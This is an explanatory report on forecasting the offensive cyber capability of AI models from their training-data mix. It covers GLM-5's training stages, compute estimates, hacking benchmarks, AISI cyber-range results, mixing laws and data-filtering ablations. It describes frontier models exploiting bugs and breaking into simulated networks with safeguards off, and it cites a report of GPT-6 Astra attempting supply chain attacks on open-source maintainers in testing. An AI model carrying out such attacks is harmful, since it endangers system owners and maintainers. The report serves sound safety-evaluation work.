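# Predicting the Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Models from Their Training Data

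## Training mixes, compute and cyber-offence tests

The offensive cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to find flaws in software, turn them into working attacks and break into computer networks. Developers try to forecast this ability before they finish a model, because training is expensive and a dangerous model needs precautions from its first day. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training uses, and some laws already impose duties based on it. Compute reflects the size of a model and the amount of material it trains on, but not the subject of that material.

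A second candidate is the data mix, the share of training data that comes from each kind of source. Two models with equal compute can differ greatly in how much code, security writing or recorded hacking practice they were trained on. This difference plausibly shows up in hacking tests, perhaps more clearly than a difference in compute would.

### What enters a model at each stage

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in long streams of text. Training runs in stages, each using different material. Most leading developers keep the details private, but Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, has been more open. *GLM-5* (2026), by its development team and colleagues at Tsinghua University, describes how they trained the model of that name.

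Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. In this stage, GLM-5 trained on 27 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and science. The team used classifiers, small programs that sort documents, to select good web pages and find rare knowledge in mediocre ones. The code in the training data came from hosting platforms and web pages containing code, and an updated collection had 28% more unique code tokens than the previous model's.

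Mid-training continues the same kind of learning on a narrower selection of data. For GLM-5 it had three steps, of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion tokens, and the length of text the model could handle at once grew to about 200,000 tokens. The team joined files from a software project with an issue (a bug report, say) and the pull request, or proposed change, that addressed it. About 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests remained after filtering, and this portion of the data holds roughly 160 billion unique tokens. The team also added synthetic agent trajectories, step-by-step records of a model using tools to complete a task, and gave them more weight in the later steps.

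Everything after that is post-training. The team first fine-tuned GLM-5 on examples of chat, reasoning, coding and agent work. When an example contained a mistake, the team kept the mistake in the text but excluded it from the training signal, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. For the coding tasks, the team built more than 10,000 simulated workspaces, known as reinforcement learning environments, from real software issues in nine programming languages. It also built thousands more for command-line work.

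A data share is a poor measure for this last stage, reinforcement learning. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and anyone with access can count what is in it. In reinforcement learning, the developer picks the tasks and the model generates the text during training, so it makes more sense to count environments and attempts. A developer could leave all hacking material out of pretraining and still supply hundreds of hacking environments afterwards. The GLM-5 team gives sizes for several ingredients of its data, but none for security material.

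### Four kinds of data

Four kinds of data matter for hacking ability. General code is ordinary software and its change history. Security texts cover attack and defence, and include advisories, textbooks, research articles and published solutions to security puzzles. Exploit data consists of programs or inputs that trigger or take advantage of particular flaws, often with the vulnerable code and its fix. Agent trajectories can record any kind of task, from fixing a web page to attacking a practice network, and they mainly teach persistence through many steps.

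Categories of training data overlap. Ordinary projects fix security holes through the same issues and pull requests as everything else, so some of GLM-5's 10 million pairs almost certainly describe vulnerabilities, but they would all be counted as general code if the data were sorted by source. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested how well models build exploits and put the public models' transcripts online. Those transcripts are both agent trajectories and exploit data. A claim that a model had "1% security data" therefore means little unless the report also explains how the data was labelled.

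There is also disagreement over which of the four should matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models, regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, security text could be a tiny share of the training data of a model that is very capable at hacking, and the shares of code and agent trajectories would matter more. But this view rests on a trend across released models, and much the same trend would appear if developers had added security tasks to their training without disclosing it.

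### Training compute, and what it leaves out

For pretraining and mid-training, a standard approximation gives the compute C from the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. In GLM-5 only a fraction of the network works on any one token, so N has to be the active parameters, about 40 billion, rather than the full 744 billion. The token budget for both stages together was 28.5 trillion. That gives

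C ≈ 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 744 billion parameters by mistake would make the estimate almost 19 times as large. The formula also leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, and the estimate excludes post-training.

If 0.1% of those tokens were security text, the model would have trained on 28.5 billion tokens of it. At 1%, it would be 285 billion, considerably more than GLM-5's entire issue and pull-request collection. The compute figure is 6.8 × 10²⁴ in both cases, because the formula counts the total number of tokens regardless of their content.

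A data type's share of the training mix doesn't show how many tokens were used or when. One percent of a 2.85-trillion-token run is 28.5 billion tokens, while one percent of a run ten times as long is 285 billion. Only experiments can settle whether the share or the amount matters more. The last step of GLM-5's mid-training used 50 billion tokens, under 0.2% of the total, but the model trained on nothing else during that step. A developer who put security material there could report a very small overall share. A useful statement of a data mix therefore has to give the shares for each stage.

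### What the tests demand

Cyber-offence evaluations differ so much in what they require that a data mix might predict one of them and fail on another.

The simplest cyber-offence tests are knowledge questions. WMDP-Cyber is a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing yields about 25%. The model takes no action and uses no tools. Training on security texts would presumably help more directly on these tests than on any other kind.

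Capture-the-flag tasks require the model to break into a vulnerable system, or part of one, and obtain a hidden string that proves it got in. Cybench is a public collection of such tasks from professional-level competitions, and AISI keeps its own suite, graded from beginner to expert. AISI points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that even the expert tasks test particular skills in isolation.

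CyberGym tests models on 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 real software projects. A model succeeds if it produces an input that crashes the program by triggering the vulnerability. Because the vulnerabilities are already known, the test measures the ability to locate and trigger a bug more than the ability to discover one from scratch.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get towards turning a known bug into a working attack. Lee and Brumley took 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gave each model the fix as a starting point. They then checked for 16 achievements in five tiers. From lowest to highest, the tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the fault, gaining limited control inside the engine's protective sandbox, accessing memory outside the sandbox, and running code of the model's choosing. In their results of May 2026, eight publicly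 available models routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and it did so on only one bug. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not then publicly available, reached the top tier on 18 of the 41 bugs. A test that only checked for crashes would have missed most of this difference. ExploitGym is larger, with 898 cases drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and tests whether a model can develop an input that triggers a flaw into a working exploit.

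The same experiment shows that a model's results can change even when its training does not. On the one bug where GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, it ran code of its own choosing when it used OpenAI's command-line tool, but fell just short in the setup that all models shared. Token limits matter too. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving on simulated networks up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Training compute and data mix cannot explain these differences, so a fair comparison has to hold tools and token limits constant.

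Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are the most demanding tests. AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks in which a model must carry out a chain of steps from first access to the final goal. AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag puzzles but, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), moved on because they were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders who watch for intruders. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Agent trajectories in the training data seem most likely to help on ranges, because a model must keep track of its progress for hours and recover from failed approaches.

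### Where the best models stand in December 2026

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed that range.

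AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, to last. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike its predecessors, has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run (12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zorz (2026), summarising the technical report in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, writes that the models received only a goal and worked out new techniques by running their own experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

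The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' stronger protections did not work in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move inside a network than to break in from outside. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or larger budgets might have raised performance.

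Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on the public ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives its score as 39.0% on a version rebuilt with bugs from the preceding three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Training data may help explain the drop from 100% to 39%. The original bugs date from 2024 onward, so the training data could have included their fixes and, in some cases, public discussion of how to exploit them. The newer bugs may also be harder, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

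OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, "Critical", for models that can either develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Both Astra models have that rating, and AISI considers its results consistent with it. The security company Irregular was more reserved about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, though "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of targets. The model scored 52% for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

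The perfect scores make forecasting harder, because two models that solve every task get the same score even if differences in their training made one more capable. Models can still score higher on the rebuilt ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which makes these benchmarks better tests of whether the data mix matters for frontier models.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

The claim that a data mix predicts hacking ability can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

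The weakest evidence is a correlation across models, where those trained on a larger share of some kind of data have higher scores. This is easy to check when developers publish both numbers, but it is also easy to misread. Companies with large budgets tend to train bigger models and collect more agent trajectories, so the share of trajectories could correlate with scores even if only compute affected the scores.

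A stricter test is whether the share of, say, exploit data in a model's training mix improves a forecast that already uses compute. One formula predicts the model's score S from compute C alone, S = a + b log C. A second formula adds the share m, S = a + b log C + c m. The researcher estimates the constants a, b and c from one group of models and then applies both formulas to other models. If the second formula makes smaller errors on those models, the share has improved the forecast. The test needs models outside the original group because the second formula has an extra constant to adjust, so it will almost certainly fit the original group at least as well as the first.

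The third meaning is causal, that changing the share changes the score. Passing the forecasting test does not establish this. Companies that specialise in security models might use a lot of security text in pretraining and also build hundreds of hacking environments for reinforcement learning. Their share of security text would predict high scores very well even if the environments produced all of the skill, and deleting the text would then barely reduce that skill. The share can also affect scores without predicting them. If every developer used the same share, it would have no correlation with scores, but the first developer to triple it might see a large jump in its score.

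The forecasting version is enough for deciding which models to examine closely, but someone hoping to make a model safer by removing data needs the causal one. Testing it requires a data ablation, which compares otherwise equal models trained with and without the data. If the total number of tokens stays fixed, something else has to replace the exploit data, and the result depends partly on whether the replacement is poetry or operating-system code. If nothing replaces it, the training run is shorter and uses less compute. For GLM-5, dropping a 1% share would cut compute by 1%, which is small enough to ignore. In a late stage where security material made up half of the tokens, removing it would halve the training in that stage, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the data's content.

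## Forecasting methods: how a data share could enter a prediction

### From compute to loss

Forecasters usually predict a model's loss first and then its test scores. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of 0.7. Forecasters start with loss because it falls smoothly as models grow, while test scores often change unevenly. They can therefore measure loss on small, cheap models and extend the curve to a large one.

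The best-known law that uses only compute came from DeepMind in 2022 and bears the name of its Chinchilla model:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. Researchers estimate the five constants E, A, α, B and β from small training runs.

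The law has no term for the data mix, but *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law's constants depend on the training set. The fitted constants therefore reflect one particular mix. If a developer fits the law on small models trained with 0.1% security text and then trains the large model with 1%, the forecast uses constants from a different mix.

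### Adding the shares

A mixing law turns the shares into variables. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two kinds of text, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixes, from 25% to 75% GitHub, and measured the loss on each kind of text separately. Once they had subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss fell in a straight line as the share rose. They then added books and tried four formulas on 32 mixes, fitting each formula on 24 of them and checking it on the other eight. They kept this one:

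L_i(r) = c_i + k_i exp(Σ_j t_ij r_j)

- L_i is the loss on held-out text of kind i, for instance code.
- r_j is the share of kind j in the training mix, and r is the full list of shares, which add up to 1.
- c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mix can remove.
- k_i sets the size of the part that the mix can change.
- t_ij is the effect of training on kind j on the loss for kind i. A negative value means that the data helps, a positive value that it hurts.

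The sum Σ_j runs over every kind of text in the mix. Model size and the number of tokens stay fixed, so every mix uses the same compute. On the eight unseen mixes, the formula's predictions of GitHub loss were off by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.88 for guessing the middle of the range.

For hacking, the values of t for security text, general code and agent trajectories, all measured on held-out exploit material, would show how well ordinary code substitutes for specialist data. When Ye and colleagues fitted the law to five broad kinds of text, most pairs had little effect on each other, and the loss on each kind depended mainly on its own share. But dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and symbolic data such as code and mathematics raised it on prose. If exploit material followed the general pattern, the share of security text would matter far more than the share of general code.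 That would seem to conflict with AISI's view that hacking skill is largely a by-product of programming and autonomy, although a model can predict the text of an exploit well and still fail to build one.

To predict losses for larger models, Ye and colleagues combined three laws. For each mix, they trained several small models briefly, extrapolated the losses to a longer run and then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses. Using models of 70 to 410 million parameters, they chose a mix for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. That model matched the final loss of the default mix after 73% of the training steps. The default mix would have needed 48% more steps, and so about half as much compute again, to match the model's final loss.

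### Small shares and large models

Security text might make up 1% of a training mix or less. In the three-way experiment by Ye and colleagues, the smallest share above zero was 12.5%. Shukor and colleagues kept every share above a minimum of 10%, and they used a formula with a different shape:

L = E + 1 / (Σ_i C_i h_i^γ_i) + A / N^α + B / D^β

The shares are now h_i. The constants C_i and γ_i describe how useful each kind of data is and how quickly its benefit levels off.

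The shape of the curve matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the part of the loss that the mix can change equals 1 when there is no security text, and that the contribution of everything else stays fixed. An exponential curve, exp(−5r), and a curve of the second type, 1/(1 + 5√r), both reduce it to about 0.29 at a 25% share. At a 1% share, the first gives 0.95 and the second 0.67. The two curves agree at 0% and 25%, but their estimates of the benefit differ almost sevenfold at 1%, the share that a developer would use. Only experiments with small shares can show which curve is closer to the truth.

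The formula above is additive, with shares and compute in separate terms, much like the forecast S = a + b log C + c m. Under this formula, extra security text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Shukor and colleagues also fitted a joint law, in which A and B vary with the shares, so the benefit of a kind of data can change with scale. They fitted both laws on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and checked them at 3 and 7 billion. For GitHub code, the error in predicted loss was 1.2% with the additive law and 2.5% with the joint law. For Wikipedia, it was 4.5% with the additive law and 2.1% with the joint law. About 10 to 20 different mixes were enough to fit the laws, so the method is practical for a developer.

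In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained 512 models of 1 million parameters, each on a different mix of 17 kinds of text. They used a decision-tree method rather than a fixed formula to learn how the shares relate to the loss. They then predicted the ranking of 64 models a thousand times larger, trained on mixes that were not used to fit the method. The rank correlation between the predicted and true orders was 97%, where 100% would be a perfect match.

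Those 64 models all had 1 billion parameters and 25 billion training tokens, so a law based only on compute would predict the same score for each. But their scores on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, ranged from 18.9% to 33.5%. Liu and colleagues expected the loss on Wikipedia to track test results best, but the loss on ordinary web pages did. Likewise, the material that people label as security text may not be what helps most on a hacking test.

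RegMix depends on rank invariance, the assumption that the best mix for a tiny model is also the best for a large one. The additive law amounts to the same assumption, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) notes. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that it does not fully hold. As their models grew, the best mix contained more general knowledge and less mathematics and code. They explain this by treating a model's parameters as a limited capacity that training divides among subjects, and their law, CAMEL, has the form

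L(r, M) = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

where M is the size of the model and s_i is the amount of subject i that the mix r supplies. Size and supply multiply each other, so the value of a given share depends on the model that receives it.

Li and colleagues fitted CAMEL on models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and used it to choose a data mix for a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the chosen mix scored 45.1%, compared with 35.4% for the best of many mixes designed by hand. Copying the best mix from small models scored almost as high, at 45.0%, but did worse on the weighted average of all seven tests. Both mixes raised the coding score by about ten points without changing the size of the model.

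Two other papers extend the method. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a law that recommends better mixes than the exponential law, RegMix or the additive law, as measured by how well the trained models predict held-out text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) covers data so scarce that developers have to repeat it, as is probably true of good exploit material. In a test with two scarce sources, its law recommended repeating Wikipedia 35 times and academic papers 17 times, which beat the best mix that weighted the two sources by size. At GLM-5's scale, a 1% share could therefore be 285 billion different tokens or 8 billion tokens repeated about 35 times, and the results would probably differ.

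It is unclear how well mixing laws work. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a finding that no method in a long list consistently beats uniform sampling, which gives each kind of data an equal share. It attributes this to missing terms for interactions between kinds of data, while *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) blames inaccurate estimates of the constants. But Shukor and colleagues found evidence in favour of the laws when they trained 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A mix chosen with their law scored 37%, uniform sampling 30%, and the dataset's standard mix 25%, which is what guessing would give.

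The criticism also matters less for forecasting risk than for choosing the best data mix. A developer choosing a mix has to distinguish between many good ones whose losses may be almost equal, while a safety team mainly needs to know whether a large increase in exploit data would make a large difference.

### From loss to a test score

All these laws predict loss, and a second formula has to turn the loss into a score. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common version:

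Acc(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This is an S-shaped curve. The score stays near its floor, b, while the loss is high, rises steeply around the loss L₀, and levels off near a + b. The constant k sets the steepness and is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in predicted loss produces a much larger error in predicted score. For example, on a test with a = 1, b = 0 and k = −10, a model whose loss is exactly L₀ = 2 scores 50%. If the mixing law predicts a loss 2% too low, which would look excellent in the first step, the predicted score is 60%, ten points too high.

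It is also unclear which loss to use. A model may improve at predicting web pages without improving at finding flaws in software. Li and colleagues needed losses on more than 200 sets of text to accurately predict scores on 14 standard tests. A cyber forecast would presumably need its own sets, drawn from vulnerable code, exploits and terminal sessions.

The flat part of the curve causes the most trouble for hacking tests. If every small model scores zero, there is no trend to extend, and a useful data mix looks the same as a useless one. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested how often the dataset that produces the better small model also produces the better large one. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets with models of 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50%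 by chance. Eight methods that fitted scaling laws across several sizes did no better for the same compute.

These figures are averages over ten multiple-choice tests. On two coding tests, small models were almost useless for ranking datasets when the researchers counted correct answers. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer, they identified the better dataset about 80% of the time. The same change did not improve the rankings on two mathematics tests. Hacking tests could behave like either the coding or the mathematics tests, and the coding results alone are not enough to tell which.

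DataDecide's 80% and RegMix's 97% measure different things. DataDecide's figure is the proportion of dataset pairs in which the better dataset was correctly chosen, judged by test scores. RegMix's is a rank correlation for loss on web pages. Some of the gap probably comes from the added difficulty of predicting test scores rather than loss.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a signal from weak models by giving them help. In one version they show the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden, and vary how many. They then fit a single curve to both the amount of compute and the amount of help, and read off the prediction for a large model with no help at all. On a test of school mathematics, models in their main series scored close to zero until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. With half of each solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸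 FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

In the best version, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the small model's choice of words. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, this version predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points, while an ordinary scaling law missed by 13. Over several model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use this method to anticipate dangerous capabilities, but did not test it on hacking. Many security puzzles have published solutions that could supply the hints. ExploitBench offers another way to get a signal, since models can earn partial credit through its 16 achievements without ever completing an attack.

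### Twenty steps in a row

Long attacks make scores jump because the success probabilities of their steps multiply. If an attack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the model completes the attack with probability p²⁰.

| Success at each step | Attack completed | Expected completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 90% | 12% | 1.2 |
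| 95% | 36% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 82% | 8.2 |

Raising the success rate at each step from 90% to 95% triples the number of completed attacks. If a developer had added a little security text to the training data between two models, an observer who saw only the number of completed attacks might conclude that the new data had given the model a new ability, when it had only halved the failure rate at each step. More compute could produce the same jump, so a sudden rise in scores is not evidence for either explanation.

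Forecasters can partly undo the effect by calculating the success rate per step from the completion rate. On AISI's 32-step range, three completions in ten attempts correspond to 96.3% per step, and six in ten to 98.4%. Recording how far each attempt gets is better, because it also distinguishes between models that never finish.

Real attacks are less regular than this. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps, and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, gets through 99% of steps and completes 82% of attacks rather than 12%. That strengthens the case for agent trajectories over security texts on long tests. But some steps are much harder than others. If one step requires a rare technique and succeeds only 10% of the time, the model can complete at most 10% of attacks. A small amount of data about that technique could then matter more than anything else in the training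 mix.

### Model families as a source of evidence

Forecasters can also learn from models that other people have already trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests. A family here is a set of models of different sizes with a similar training recipe, such as Llama 2. Three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and they correspond roughly to general ability, reasoning and programming. For a model m in family f, the method uses two equations:

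S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

score_m ≈ σ(β · S_m + α)

S_m is the three ability numbers and C_m is training compute. The constant θ_f is the rate at which a family converts extra compute into ability, and ν_f is the family's starting point. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve, and β and α are the same for every family. Families therefore differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Two models with the same abilities get the same result from the second equation, even if they belong to different families.

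A data share could enter through the constants θ_f or ν_f. Suppose ability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute, and a model family trained on a lot of code scores 0.3 higher than other families at the same compute. Its models would match the others with about half the compute, since 10^0.3 is about 2. Ruan and colleagues did not try to explain the constants by data shares. The constants also reflect differences in architecture, data quality and training method, and only a regression across many released models could begin to separate these effects.

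Using data from weaker models alone, the method accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of general agent tasks, and HumanEval had a large weight in both predictions. This supports the idea that programming ability carries over to agent work, and perhaps to hacking. However, the method needs a model's scores on ordinary tests to predict its scores on harder ones, so it cannot start from a data mix that a developer declares before training.

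*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high end of the scores that models reach after post-training at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average. The high end is closer to what a regulator would want to know. It follows an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off. The paper attributes the loose link between compute and performance partly to data choices and post-training.

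### Hacking scores as a target

A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no fitted law that predicts a cyber-offence score from data shares. Developers may have such laws and keep them private.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), the closest published forecast, predicts Cybench scores by date but does not include training data as a variable. It predicted that the leading score in January 2026 would be 55% with basic tools and prompting and 66% with better ones. Its best guess for reaching 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. That three-year interval is too wide to help a developer decide whether its next model needs special precautions.

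*Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject, and proposes that performance on security tasks peaks at an intermediate model size because larger models tend to "repair" the anomalies that reveal an attack. The main evidence is a plot of twelve models' scores on a test of security judgement. One model, StarCore, had extra training on a special format of security data and did better than larger models without it. That fits the view that data can outweigh size, but the models differ in many other ways, and the test covers recognising threats, not carrying out attacks. The proposed peak is also hard to extend to offence, where the newest models have been setting the records on AISI's ranges.

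These methods have also been tested only with far less compute than current models use. Shukor and colleagues checked their laws on language models trained with up to about 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for GLM-5. The largest models in DataDecide used about a tenth as much compute as the largest in Shukor and colleagues' tests. The mixing laws also cover only pretraining and mid-training, so a forecast for a current model would need another term for reinforcement learning, which data shares do not capture.

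## Experiments that remove data before training

A data ablation, which removes one kind of data before training, is the most direct way to find out whether that data matters. Since 2025 several teams have run ablations, mostly to try to make models safer, by removing material on dangerous biology, medicine or viral proteins. The results are much better evidence of causation than a fitted law, but nearly all concern factual knowledge rather than skills like hacking.

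### Building a filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with more science and instructions. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio (the biology counterpart of WMDP-Cyber), a multiple-choice test of related but harmless facts.

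Their filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subject, and pruning reduced these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to delete. Filtering added less than 1% to the total compute.

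The strict version of the filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. Adding the classifier in mid-training cut the deleted share there to 4.96%. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens, so compute stayed the same. Where the classifier was in use, the team replaced the deleted documents with biology documents the classifier had approved. The comparison is therefore between dangerous biology and ordinary biology, which is much more informative than a comparison with random web pages.

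### How far the scores fell

A model can easily beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models chose the correct answer to 405 questions without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 questions and kept 868. They also made a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

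| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

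The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze version, but on multiple choice they kept about half of their advantage over guessing, perhaps because some shortcuts remained. Using the full set of questions would have exaggerated the effect, since the strict filter lowered the score on the full set by 13 points but on the 868 harder questions by less than 9. WMDP-Cyber has the same format, so removal experiments that rely on it would need the same precautions.

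Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above random guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly.

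Chen and colleagues also compared filters. The classifier that did best on labelled test documents was a large model given written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1. But when they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter did not reduce the trained model's harmful knowledge, and the model's score on that measure rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which a model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A developer estimating how much security text its training data contains could make the same mistake by relying on a classifier's score on unrealistic test documents.

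### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few dangerous lines. Models can learn from such scattered text. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not afford models large enough to show a dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of the neighbouring subject, biology.

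Rathi and Radford used a classifier to mark each medical token in a large collection of educational web pages. In one version, the marked tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them, much as the GLM-5 team treated mistakes in its agent examples. The other version replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder. With models of 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford tested thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did.

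They express the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the ratio of the filtered model's compute to the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering.

The slowdown is measured in terms of loss, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not make test scores 7,000 times worse. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in performance in the subjects that Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. When another model graded written answers to common health questions, it rated the token-filtered models' answers about ten times less correct than the baseline's. Such tests could not show the effect of filtering on smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too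 weak.

### Why the effect grows with scale

Across the models in the study, which started at 61 million parameters, the slowdown increased with size. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that loss on medical text follows L = aC^(−α) without the filter and L = bC^(−β) with it, leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly with compute, so β is smaller than α. If C₀ is the compute at which the unfiltered model matches the filtered one, then aC₀^(−α) = bC^(−β), and the slowdown is

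C / C₀ = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown grows with compute. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and suggests a reason. A small model mostly learns grammar and other general patterns, which it can pick up from any text, so it loses little when the data on one subject is removed. A large model has already learned those patterns, and more of its further improvement comes from facts specific to that subject, which other text cannot supply.

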